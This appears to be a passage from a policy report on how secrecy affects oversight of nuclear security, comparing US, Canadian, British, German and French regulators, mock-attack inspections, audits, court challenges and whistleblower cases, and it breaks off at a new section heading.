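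Canada publishes summary results for each site. CNSC's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024* (2025) rates security at the Darlington plant in Ontario as satisfactory. It also records 13 reportable security events during the year and a major security inspection that led to 11 notices of non-compliance and 3 recommendations. The details are confidential. CNSC staff say that there was no immediate risk and that they are satisfied with the licensee's progress on corrections.

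The report is much more specific on other subjects. Darlington's workplace safety findings involved warning signs and scaffolding, and one week's tritium release reached 1,246 curies, above the action level of 1,030, so readers can judge those problems for themselves. The 11 security notices could concern paperwork or a gate that didn't lock, and readers have to rely on the word "satisfactory". The counts are still somewhat useful, because a sharp rise from one year to the next would give a legislator or journalist a reason to ask questions.

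### Listing measures or requiring results

German law shows that a public rule can contain very little detail. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a licence depends on the necessary protection against disruptive acts and other interference by third parties. Restricted guidelines and assumed attack loads supply the details. These loads are the forces a structure must withstand, so they serve much the same purpose as a DBT. The public can debate the duty set out in the Act, but the Act offers almost no basis for judging whether a particular building meets it.

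Canada switched from one approach to the other while drafting its regulations. The 2022 draft required two barriers around the protected area of a high-security site. Licensees objected to the cost and the loss of space. The final text requires one barrier and at least two other security measures, which together must detect intruders and delay them long enough for a response. Anyone who knew the draft rule could have asked whether a site had two barriers. Compliance with the final rule depends mainly on whether the delay is long enough, and the analysis of that is in the licensee's security plan.

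The regulations also let a site operate without its own armed response force if other measures are sufficient. The licensee must give the CNSC 90 days' notice and evidence that the arrangement will work, whereas the American proposal would require a licensee to get approval before relying on outside responders alone.

Secrecy does not seem to be the main reason for these changes. The CNSC wanted to remove obstacles to small reactors and new technology. It also expects the regulations to bring benefits of 221.5 million Canadian dollars, of which 196.8 million comes mainly from letting licensees decide their own security staffing. Outsiders lose information as a side effect, much as they would if the NRC deleted its minimum of ten armed responders.

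How much this loss matters depends on how useful the lists were. If a rule requires a certain number of fences or guards, outsiders can check whether a site complies, but not whether it could defeat an attack. The number can also become outdated as attackers find better tools, and it helps attackers who read the rule. A rule that requires a result is closer to what the public cares about, but outsiders cannot tell whether the site achieves it, so they depend more on the regulator's competence and independence.

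In Canada, members of the public and environmental groups raised a similar concern and asked the CNSC to maintain or strengthen existing security. The CNSC answered that licensees would have to demonstrate the required results and that it would assess them. This will reassure people who already trust the CNSC, but it gives others little to check. Few outsiders took part in the later stages. Of 107 comments on the 2022 draft, 103 came from industry and 4 from members of the public.

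A government can also decide separately how prescriptive a rule is and how much of it to publish. Canada prescribed fence heights and classified them. British rules on vetting staff are still prescriptive, but ONR withholds the annex on mandatory clearance levels. Conversely, a regulator could publish a required result without describing the attacker. The CNSC plans to define vital areas by measurable radiation doses, and similar information is already available in IAEA documents. If the CNSC publishes these dose thresholds, outsiders will know how much harm the protection has to prevent, even though the strength of the attacker stays secret.

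The table sets the British and Canadian arrangements beside the American one.

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the public text | Types of attack, weapons and inside help, without figures | What attackers might want, with a warning about insiders | Anyone with the capability, motivation and intent |
| Who sets the secret threat | The NRC | A ministry, using intelligence assessments | The CNSC, with further threats identified by each licensee |
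| Who may read restricted details | Cleared people with a work-related reason | People who need them and can protect them | High-security licensees and their security officers for the DBT; people with a need to know for classified guidance |
| Measures in the public text | Several fixed minimums, some of which the NRC proposes to delete | Mostly broad principles | Some fixed minimums, with more left to the licensee than before |
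| Main restricted documents | Adversary characteristics documents, some guides, security plans | DBT, thirteen annexes, security plans | DBT, two regulatory documents, security plans |

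## Who checks the secret part, and what have they found?

Outsiders cannot compare a plant's defenses with the attacker it must defeat, so they rely on cleared reviewers, who are the inspectors, auditors, judges and legislators allowed to see the secret details. The United States has the fullest public record of these reviewers' work because its regulators, congressional auditors and inspectors general all publish some of their findings.

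### Mock attacks at power plants

NRC inspectors do most of the checking. They look at guard training, alarms and access controls, and every three years they test a plant's whole defense in a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack by a trained team. The agency began these inspections in 1991 and at first held one at each plant every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It moved to three years after the September 11 attacks, and Congress required that interval by law in 2005. The law also requires the Commission to simulate the DBT as far as practicable and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

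An inspection takes two separate weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its written strategy and play out attacks on a model of the site. Then, with help from the US Special Operations Command, they design scenarios to test possible weak points. Between the two weeks, the mock attackers rehearse while the licensee prepares instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. According to an NRC background paper on the program, the licensee can also object to any part of a scenario it considers unrealistic or outside the DBT. In the second week, the attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live fire, and a separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant.

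The attackers come from the industry. Its trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), manages one team, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams and watch for conflicts of interest.

The latest annual account is NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. The agency held 18 force-on-force inspections that year, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility, and planned two exercises per inspection.

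| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers disabled part of the target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to protect the target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors could not judge it | 0 |
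| Canceled | Bad weather (two) or a lapse in government funding (one) | 3 |

From 2018 through 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. It rated all eight Green, which means very low security significance. That rating seems odd for an exercise the defenders lost, and the public report doesn't explain it.

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and mock attackers achieved their objective at 27 of those tested, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026), a critical history by the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lyman agrees that performance has improved significantly since then. The size of the improvement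 is hard to measure because the older figure is for plants, the newer one is for exercises, and the assumed attacker has changed in ways the public cannot see.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a plant would lose one in ten attacks of the kind it must defeat (an invented figure). In an inspection with two independent exercises, it would win both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about four inspections in five would end without a loss. With one exercise, nine in ten would. Inspectors can learn from a drill that the guards win, but the published outcome doesn't include what they learn.

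The figures for routine inspections raise a different problem, because an outsider can't tell how much of the drop in findings comes from better security and how much from changes in inspection. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections of all kinds in 2025, 10 percent fewer than in 2024, and recorded 64 findings, 48 percent fewer. In June 2025 it told its inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples that each procedure requires, so they may have looked at less. The NRC attributes the drop to both fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and a change in how it inspects.

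Cybersecurity still produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* later found, in 2026, that the guidance for cybersecurity inspections lacks clarity.

Congress receives more information than the public. The law calls for a report in both classified and unclassified form, and the NRC sends Congress a restricted companion with details of each finding and more about the mock attacks. Members of the two responsible committees can therefore ask what went wrong, while everyone else can ask only how often something did.

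### Handing the exercises to the plants

The public may soon no longer learn how many exercises licensees fail, either. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, argued that the labels had fostered a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that simulations and time-outs can skew results. Losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself, though inspectors would still record weaknesses and licensees would still have to correct them. King noted that the NRC would have to revise the annual report to Congress because there would be no formal outcomes to report.

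The commissioners agreed in April and went further. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out their decision, which lets licensees do more of the scenario planning during the current cycle, ending in 2028. Until then, the NRC will run one exercise per inspection and also inspect one that the licensee runs. After that, it will only observe one exercise, which the licensee will run.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still pick the target and that licensees would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better than the NRC does. This is plausible, since an attacker with inside help would also know the plant well. But a licensee also has a reason to avoid the scenario it fears most. NRC approval of each scenario makes such avoidance less likely only if the inspectors know the site well enough to notice what is missing, and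 Groom says they know it less well than the licensee does.

The NRC now protects against conflicts of interest with independent attackers, standardized laser equipment and scenarios it writes itself. None of these protections applies when the agency observes an exercise run by a licensee. The commissioners told staff to work out how to move away from the attackers and equipment the NRC provides, and to describe the plan by June 2028.

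Lyman calls the change legally dubious and points out that the staff never offered it to the commissioners as an option. Its legality depends on the 2005 law, under which the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. This could mean that the NRC has to run the exercises itself, or that it has to run only the evaluation, which could include watching an exercise. The second reading is grammatically reasonable but fits poorly with the duty to limit conflicts of interest.

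Two smaller changes affect how hard the tests will be. NRC staff plan to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would cap the number of DBT features in any one exercise. They also plan to stop physically testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and assess them by other means. King conceded that people might think the exercises no longer cover the full DBT. The public could not tell how much of the DBT a given exercise left out.

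### What congressional auditors found in the DBT

Even if guards defeat the assumed attacker in a mock attack, officials may have assumed too weak an attacker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that possibility at the request of a House subcommittee chairman. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) traced how the NRC arrived at the DBT it imposed by order in April 2003.

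GAO's auditors read the NRC's assessments of the terrorist threat, the draft DBT that its staff circulated in January 2003, NEI's written objections, the staff's final recommendations and the commissioners' votes. They interviewed three of the four commissioners who made the decision and asked officials at the FBI and other agencies for their view of the threat. They could therefore trace each assumed characteristic of the attacker from the first draft to the final order.

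| Part of the DBT | What NRC staff did after comments | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Recommended an increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | Cut the draft size to the one NEI had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
| Weapons | Dropped several that NEI had opposed and kept at least one other | Removed two more |
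| Violent insider | Kept, despite NEI's objection | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |
| Weight each attacker could carry | Recommended a maximum | Lowered it |

NEI had argued that a bomb of the size in the draft was improbable and that some sites lacked the land to keep one at a safe distance. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. NRC officials told GAO that they had made the changes after further analyzing the intelligence and what defenses were reasonable, and had not simply given in to the industry. But GAO observed that staff had adopted changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed".

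GAO considered the process generally logical and well defined, but it criticized the NRC for having the same staff analyze the intelligence and collect industry comments at the same time. This created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat. GAO did not establish that it had, and the staff's decision to keep the violent insider in the threat is some evidence against it. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than GAO's own conclusion when she told Congress that GAO had detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

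The commissioners' role in the decision seems at least as important. They removed two weapons for which GAO thought the staff had a strong case, and gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision. In their written votes, one commissioner called the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, which plants need not defend against. Another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether a private force could reasonably handle it.

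GAO also found that individual commissioners had given weight to factors such as the cost and practicality of defensive measures. This seems to conflict with the Commission's 2007 statement that it had kept economic factors out of its decision on adequate protection. Both accounts could be true, because what private guards can reasonably do may depend partly on the cost of their equipment, but only someone with access to the votes could have compared the two.

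Nobody could have learned this from the public rule, because the phrase "suitable weapons" would read the same whether the commissioners had kept those two weapons or removed them. To find the change, a reviewer had to compare restricted drafts and know which comments had arrived between them. GAO included the details in a classified version of its report and left them out of the public one, so an ordinary reader learns that the vehicle bomb shrank, but not its size before or after.

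The NRC accepted part of the criticism. Its executive director explained that, to move quickly after September 11, staff had consulted the industry while still analyzing the threat. In a formal reply to Congress, NRC (2006) said it had since given other branches the job of receiving industry comments. But it refused GAO's request for explicit criteria on what a private force can reasonably defend against, because detailed criteria could "unduly" restrict the commissioners' judgment. GAO replied that general criteria would have been enough.

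### The Y-12 break-in

The Energy Department (DOE) oversees its own nuclear weapons sites, which the NRC does not regulate. One is the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium in a dedicated building. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) notes that three antiwar activists, including an 82-year-old nun, got into the complex on July 28, 2012.

The DOE Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, investigated. Its *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) described "multiple system failures on several levels". Guards had responded ineptly to alarms, and the site had failed to maintain critical security equipment and relied too much on compensatory measures, which substitute for normal protection while it is out of order.

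Reviewers could have found the unmaintained equipment and the habit of relying on substitutes before the break-in. Many people with clearance worked at Y-12 or supervised it, so any assurance from them that the site was secure was worth little. Private contractors ran the site and its guard force, and the inspector general also pointed to problems in the department's system for governing them.

About a month later, a DOE inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard's patrol vehicle, the day before a sample of guards was due to take it. The department suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

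Oak Ridge Today (2012) traced how the copy got there. Headquarters officials had emailed the test for comment to the local federal office and to B&W, the contractor running the site. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, WSI Oak Ridge, who sent it to two more members of the guard force. None of the three was a "trusted agent", someone with permission to see test material in advance. By the next day the document no longer showed what it was, and it spread widely.

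The inspector general found no evidence of cheating but questioned some of the testimony. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, the original email asked only whether the questions suited Y-12 and gave no specific instructions for protecting them. The department's order on trusted agents did not mention written tests of this kind.

The people who passed the test around worked for the site and presumably had the clearances their jobs required, so no leak to the public was needed. A clearance means a person can be trusted not to help an attacker, but a test must also be kept secret from the people who will take it. GAO had seen a milder version of this problem at an NRC exercise, where an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach.

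### Reviewers from abroad

The IAEA organizes visits by foreign experts, who might find what a country's own officials miss, through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). A government invites a mission, and specialists from other countries compare the country's laws and the protection at selected sites with the Convention and INFCIRC/225. By 2012 the United States had supported 45 missions in 27 countries, according to *International Nuclear Security Program* (2012), a presentation by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for Y-12.

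IPPAS reports are confidential, though governments may publish their own report or a summary, and some have. Governments would probably be more reluctant to invite reviewers who published the gaps they found. But the arrangement also means the government under review decides whether a mission comes and whether outsiders learn what it found.

The United States has more leverage when it checks nuclear material it supplied. Between 1974 and 2012, American teams made more than 170 visits to 48 countries to see whether other governments were protecting such material adequately. A government that wants American nuclear exports has a strong reason to let the teams in and correct any problems they find.

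IPPAS missions and American teams both measure a country's security against INFCIRC/225. They can notice a missing barrier, or a government with no proper method for setting its DBT, but they have no agreed minimum attacker to compare the DBT with. NTI's proposed baseline threat would give them a rough minimum for that comparison.

### Few reviewers and no outside audience

Cleared review works best when the reviewer can insist on a repair and come back to check it. GAO watched one NRC exercise at which the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". Inspectors stayed until the owner had installed extra equipment, and they decided to return for a second inspection. The owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and at the second inspection the NRC concluded that the site had defended itself adequately. The NRC acknowledges that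 the exercises reveal weaknesses that are not readily visible in plans and other documents, so rereading the security plan might never have exposed the problem.

Few people do this work, and each sees a small part of the system. GAO's auditors read 27 inspection reports and visited four plants to study the new defenses. They warned that the visits did not support conclusions about all plants. Their report appeared almost three years after the commissioners voted. Under the NRC staff's proposal for new exercises, a team leader and one inspector would have two days to approve a scenario that the licensee wrote. Staff also estimated that baseline security inspections would fall from an average of 287 hours a year at each site to between 149 and 170.

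The reviewers also need help from the people they are reviewing. The NRC gave GAO some documents with other agencies' classified passages blacked out. When GAO asked to see selected passages, every agency but one agreed. The NRC also had GAO remove Safeguards Information from the public version, so the agency under criticism influenced how much of the criticism the public could read. GAO considered the two versions substantially the same, but readers of the public one can't check this. At Y-12 the department let contractors comment on a test of their own guards. The inspector general thought this should happen as little as possible, and only where gaps in federal coverage made it necessary.

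A cleared reviewer can also be right and still be overruled. According to Lyman, the NRC canceled its mock attacks in 1998 after pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent that other staff endorsed, but senior managers refused to reverse the decision. The dissenters then leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC reinstated the program.

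Orrik had the clearance, the expertise and the test results, but he got his way only after people without clearance heard about the dispute. They could follow it without knowing any plant's weak points, because anyone can understand a figure like 27 failures at 57 plants. If the NRC stops recording whether the guards won, a future dissenter will have no such official figure to cite.

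## What can the public and the courts challenge when the details are secret?

People without clearance can comment on a proposed rule, sue the regulator or report what they have seen at a plant, but the facts they would need for a precise objection are usually in documents they cannot read. In the United States, this problem led to an open dispute over the NRC's 2007 DBT rule.

### The charge of secret law

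The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them. Several commenters argued that the NRC had followed these steps but given the public little to comment on. They called this a secret rulemaking because the figures were in restricted documents that the agency could revise on its own. Some added that the NRC was turning its secret 2003 orders into a regulation to avoid scrutiny.

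Others objected that NEI, the industry's trade group, had seen drafts of those documents and the public had not. They wanted the agency to disclose only the general principles it had discussed with the industry and to withhold the sensitive details.

The NRC replied that the restricted documents were only guidance, which the Act lets agencies write without public comment. It also pointed out that people had commented on the number of attackers, the amount of explosives and the types of weapons without seeing any restricted document. It said NEI had clearance and needed the drafts to help licensees plan their defenses. The agency said it had neither received nor considered any non-public comments on the rule.

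Secrecy limits what public comments can achieve. Anyone can argue that a plant should prepare for 12 attackers (an invented figure), but they can't know whether the NRC has already chosen 15, and they can't criticize the reasoning behind its number.

The statement about non-public comments may well be true of the rulemaking, but it leaves out that NEI had objected to the draft figures in 2003, before the NRC settled them in its orders. By the time the public commented on the general wording, the industry had already commented on the details while they could still be changed.

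Outsiders had at least forced the NRC to hold a public rulemaking. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, had sued the agency for revising the DBT without one. By Public Citizen's account, the suit became moot when the agency agreed to hold one. The two groups then sued over the resulting rule.

### The DBT rule in court

In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the groups and the State of New York asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the rule. They mainly argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily by leaving out attacks from the air. They also argued that it had let costs limit the protection of the public and had improperly relied on information the public could not see. The court rejected every claim, although one of the three judges dissented on air attacks.

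Courts review such rules narrowly. The judges could not replace the NRC's judgment with their own, but they could overturn the rule if the agency had ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted the evidence before it or given an implausible explanation. The majority accepted that an airliner is more like a missile than like a truck, because private guards have no weapons that could stop it and nobody to fight after the impact. The majority also found it plausible that other federal agencies would prevent most such attacks and that measures at the plants would limit the damage from the rest. It noted that the legal standard of adequate protection allows some risk.

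All three judges rejected the objection to secret rulemaking entirely, and the court dealt with it in a single paragraph. The petitioners had relied on cases in which agencies failed to publish general factual information, but Congress had specifically authorized the NRC to withhold Safeguards Information, and the Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for material of that kind. The court also cited a 1968 ruling that the agency may act on information in its own files and on its own expertise.

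The ruling on cost shows the limits of this kind of review. The petitioners argued in their brief that the NRC had never adequately explained how it decides what private guards can reasonably handle, and that the decision was really based on cost. The court found "no basis in the record" for the allegation about cost. It relied on the Commission's explanation and its consistent statements that cost had played no part. GAO's auditors, however, had been able to read the commissioners' votes on the 2003 orders, where cost did come up.

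Judge Sidney Thomas, who dissented on air attacks, focused on the NRC's evidence. The agency cited detailed, secret engineering studies that it said confirmed a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous radioactivity. Every other study in the record, including work the NRC had commissioned, indicated that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash, and the agency's explanation did not mention those studies. Thomas wrote in a footnote that "we must accept on faith" what the secret studies showed, because the NRC had not offered them to the judges for private review, even in redacted form.

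Thomas's objection is much narrower than the charge of secret law. He agreed that the NRC could withhold Safeguards Information from the public, but objected that it had asked the court to trust its conclusion over contrary public evidence without explaining why the two differed. Because the list of attacks was public, anyone could see that the rule omitted aircraft, but secrecy kept them from testing the NRC's reason for the omission.

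### Diablo Canyon

Mothers for Peace had more success with a different statute. In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric applied to the NRC for a license to store spent fuel in dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The group, the Sierra Club and a local resident wanted the NRC to consider the environmental consequences of a terrorist attack on the storage facility. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the significant environmental effects of their decisions and inform the public that they have done so.

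The NRC refused to consider attacks under NEPA at all. It gave four reasons: attacks were too remote from the licensing decision, nobody could calculate their likelihood, the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four as grounds for a blanket refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006).

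The court found it hard to see how attacks could be too speculative to study when the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of them. The agency also did not need an exact probability. It already analyzed likely weapons and methods of attack for its security rules, and could use the same kind of analysis to estimate environmental effects. On the third reason, the court thought the NRC had confused a request to study an attack with a request to imagine the worst possible one.

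The court's answer on secrecy was the most useful for outsiders. The court said that security might justify changing the procedure but did not exempt the NRC from the law. The public could still contribute information to the NRC's analysis, even if it could not see the analysis itself. The court sent the case back to the NRC.

The NRC then produced a new assessment in 2007 that considered ground assaults and the impact of a large aircraft. It concluded that the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem even in the most severe plausible cases. The NRC withheld the specific attack scenarios and the amounts of radioactive material it had assumed would escape. The dose estimate depends on both, so readers could not repeat the calculation.

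Mothers for Peace asked for protected access to the evidence in a closed hearing. The NRC gave the group a list of documents and let it dispute, from the public record, whether the agency had good grounds for withholding each one, but did not let the group read them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), in an opinion by Judge Thomas, who had dissented in the 2009 case.

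Thomas relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy facility in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Court had held that an agency may have to consider environmental effects even when secrecy prevents it from publishing the results. He concluded that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act gave the group a right to a closed hearing, so the NRC could decide whether to hold one. He also found it reasonable for the agency to decide that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit, even if participants were ordered to keep the material confidential.

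The court acknowledged that the NRC might have procedures for closed hearings and that the lawyer and expert for Mothers for Peace might already have the right clearances, but neither possibility changed the result. This was a serious limit for the group, because even with clearances its representatives were not entitled to read the evidence.

One of the group's arguments was that an attacker could ignite the fuel and its metal cladding, spreading contamination over a wide area. The NRC declined to hold a hearing on this scenario, partly because that would require disclosing a substantial amount of secret information. The court accepted that reason because the staff knew about such scenarios and had assured the Commission that these did not change the conclusion. The group had won the right to submit its concern, but it could not question the people who dismissed it.

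The 2006 victory was also limited to the states covered by the Ninth Circuit. Elsewhere, the NRC continued to maintain that NEPA does not require it to analyze terrorist attacks. In connection with that position, the 2011 opinion cites a 2009 Third Circuit decision in a case brought by New Jersey.

### The Brunsbüttel license

A German court reached a very different result in a case about a spent fuel store at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant in northern Germany. According to the judgment of the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the state's higher administrative court, the federal radiation protection office licensed the store in November 2003 for 40 years and up to 80 casks. A man who lived about six kilometers away sued in February 2004, arguing that the office had not ensured the necessary protection against a deliberate airliner crash or attackers with armor-piercing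 weapons.

He lost at first, but the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), Germany's Federal Administrative Court, set aside that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the duty to protect a store against attack also protects individual neighbors. A neighbor could therefore sue by describing a gap in the protection, if the attack was likely enough to count and its consequences serious enough. He could demand the required level of protection, but not a particular wall or guard.

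The neighbor still had to argue about an assessment he could read only in part. After the court asked for it, the office handed over an expert study from 2003 with much of the text missing. From what remained, he inferred that the experts had assumed one attacker or a small group with outdated weapons. He thought they should have assumed at least ten well-trained people. The office replied that secrecy prevented it from going into more detail and that further investigation could not refute its judgment. The store's operator argued that the suit should become inadmissible if secrecy made a decisive fact impossible to establish.

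On paper, the German judges had little more power than the American ones. The authority alone decides which risks society should accept, and a court may check only whether the authority's assessment rests on sufficient data and reflects the state of science and technology at the time. But a court can't check even that without some evidence of what the authority did.

At the hearing on June 18, 2013, the office's representative dictated a formal decision into the record stating that the store needed no protection against a deliberate crash of an Airbus A380, the largest airliner. The next day, the court annulled the license, including this addition. It held that the license was unlawful and violated the neighbor's rights because the office had not shown that it had properly investigated and assessed the attack risks. The office could not fill the gaps with evidence it was unwilling to disclose.

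The court ruled on the assessment and did not find that the store was unsafe. The state government made that distinction in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Standortzwischenlager in Schleswig-Holstein* (2015), when a legislator suggested otherwise. The building may have been well protected when the court annulled its license, but neither the neighbor nor the public could tell whether it was.

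The federal court left the decision in place on January 8, 2015. The neighbor had won, but the casks already in the building still had to be stored. Eight days later, the state ministry responsible for nuclear supervision issued an order on their continued storage, according to MELUR's *Bericht der Landesregierung zur Situation im Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2015). The operator applied for a new license in November 2015. The federal regulator's assessment of the application, BASE's *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2025), is dated almost ten years later.

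Brunsbüttel was also unusual within Germany. Bavaria's higher administrative court had dismissed neighbors' suits against another storage facility in January 2006, as it recounts in a later case (Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2024).

### How German law changed

The federal government responded by trying to settle in statute who decides which attacks a nuclear site must withstand. On June 10, 2021, parliament adopted the seventeenth amendment to the Atomic Energy Act (Bundestag, *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, 2021). A new section 44 is headed "Funktionsvorbehalt", meaning that the law reserves a task to the executive. Under the draft text quoted in Fouquet's *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme* for parliament, the competent authority determines which attacks a site must assume.

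The government presented this as a clarification, since the courts already accepted that the executive should make such difficult and uncertain judgments. In evidence to parliament, Compagnini, an official from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, supported the change. She argued that the authorities have the experts and resources to make the judgment, and that a written rule would give the courts legal certainty.

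Opponents replied that neighbors could still sue but that the right would lose most of its value. If the court must accept the authority's definition of the threat, a neighbor can win only by showing that the decision was arbitrary. That may overstate the change, because a court could presumably still ask whether the authority had investigated properly. But the Brunsbüttel neighbor won by challenging the quality of the assessment, and the amendment gives future authorities a stronger argument that judges should defer to it.

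As a counterweight, an environment committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed a section 44a on the duty to produce documents and information in court cases (Bundesrat, *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, 2021). This would have dealt with the evidence problem more directly than section 44 did, since judges who defer to an authority's view of the threat may still want to read how it reached that view.

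The American and German courts both accepted that some information must stay secret and that the executive should judge the threat. They differed over who should lose when secrecy leaves a dispute unresolved. In the United States, the challenger lost, even where its representatives might have qualified to see the evidence. In the Brunsbüttel case, the state lost because it had to justify its license. The German approach gives an authority a strong reason to prepare an assessment that it can explain in court. But it can invalidate a sound license, and it did not give the neighbor the information he lacked.

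### Inspection findings and the guards at Peach Bottom

Most people who worry about a plant will never sue. They depend on published inspection results or on an insider who speaks up. Until August 2004, the public could look up the findings of a power plant's security inspections much as it could look up its safety findings. The NRC then stopped publishing the security findings because it thought they might help an attacker.

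The agency partly reversed this decision in 2006, when it began to release the cover letters of security inspection reports. A reader could learn from a letter whether inspectors had found a problem, but not what it was. The letters let the public see that a plant had a poor record without revealing specific weaknesses, such as a broken alarm. They did little to help anyone judge whether the plant had fixed the right thing.

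In March 2007, the NRC received a warning from someone who did know what was wrong, and mishandled it. A former security manager at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania wrote to the agency that guards were sleeping on duty. NRC regional staff asked Exelon, the company that ran the plant, to investigate. Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the claim, and the NRC closed the case.

Meanwhile, a guard had filmed colleagues asleep in the "ready room", where armed responders wait for an alarm. The video reached WCBS, a New York television station, which told the NRC about it in September 2007. The agency then sent its own inspection team, which confirmed that guards had been inattentive on several occasions. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut, which supplied the guards, and the NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine.

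The NRC's inspector general examined why the video had exposed the problem but the letter had not. The inspector general's 2008 report criticized regional staff for relying on Exelon's investigation and for not seeking more information from the letter's author. The NRC had the authority to visit the ready room itself. Instead, it referred the allegation to Exelon, which meant asking a company to find evidence against its own contractor, and then treated the lack of evidence as settling the matter.

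The inspection team also concluded that the plant's other layers of security had remained in place, so the sleeping guards had not left it defenseless. That may be correct, but the public had to trust an agency that had just dismissed a true complaint.

### What French legislators could not see

Legislators can run into the same problem. In late 2017, Greenpeace activists entered the grounds of two French nuclear plants, Cattenom and Cruas. The National Assembly set up a commission of inquiry into nuclear safety and security, which reported in the summer of 2018.

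A French commission of inquiry can summon witnesses and demand documents, except documents kept secret for national defense or state security. The legislators could question officials and the plants' operator, EDF, about the intrusions and the protection of spent fuel pools, but they could not read the classified studies needed to check the answers. Greenpeace had published a criticism of the pools, and the official reply relied partly on material the inquiry could not examine.

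The inquiry's rapporteur, Barbara Pompili, proposed that a small group of legislators receive clearance to see classified information on civil nuclear power, on the model of the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. She did not ask the government to publish these studies. Her proposal would have let parliament form its own informed view, but the public would still have had to trust the few members with clearance.

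### Would disclosure have helped?

A regulator can reasonably reply to its critics that publishing the restricted details would help attackers and would not have prevented most of these failures. This is clearly right about Peach Bottom, where publishing the security plan would not have kept the guards awake. The NRC had a letter about the sleeping guards six months before it acted. It needed an office that would speak to the complainant and send its own staff to inspect, preferably at night and without telling the company.

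The reply is less convincing for inspection findings. A weakness that still exists should stay secret, but an attacker gains much less from a problem that the plant has already corrected. The NRC could have published many findings after a delay, with the locations removed. No public evidence shows that its 2004 decision caused a particular security failure, but the decision took away information that local officials and journalists could have used to press a plant to improve. The cover letters restored only part of that information.

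In the court cases, the challengers mostly needed someone independent to read the evidence. A judge could have read the NRC's aircraft studies in private, and a cleared expert could have checked the assumptions behind the Diablo Canyon dose estimate. Either step would have carried some risk of a leak, but far less than publication, and the NRC already accepted that kind of risk when it showed draft threat documents to a trade association.

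Private access would not have been enough by itself. If a court may overturn a threat assessment only when it is arbitrary, a judge who reads every page and finds the assessment weak may still have to uphold it. Opponents of section 44 in Germany raised this concern, and it also applies to the proposed duty to produce documents. The neighbor at Brunsbüttel won without ever seeing the full study, because the court was willing to hold the gaps against the authority.

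## Does secrecy slow learning between nuclear facilities?

Secrecy can also keep information from people who would use it to improve security, such as managers and engineers at other plants. The industry's system for sharing safety lessons gives a rough idea of what they might be missing. The best public evidence about security comes from a study of spent fuel storage that the US National Academy of Sciences finished in 2004.

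### How one plant's fault becomes another's repair

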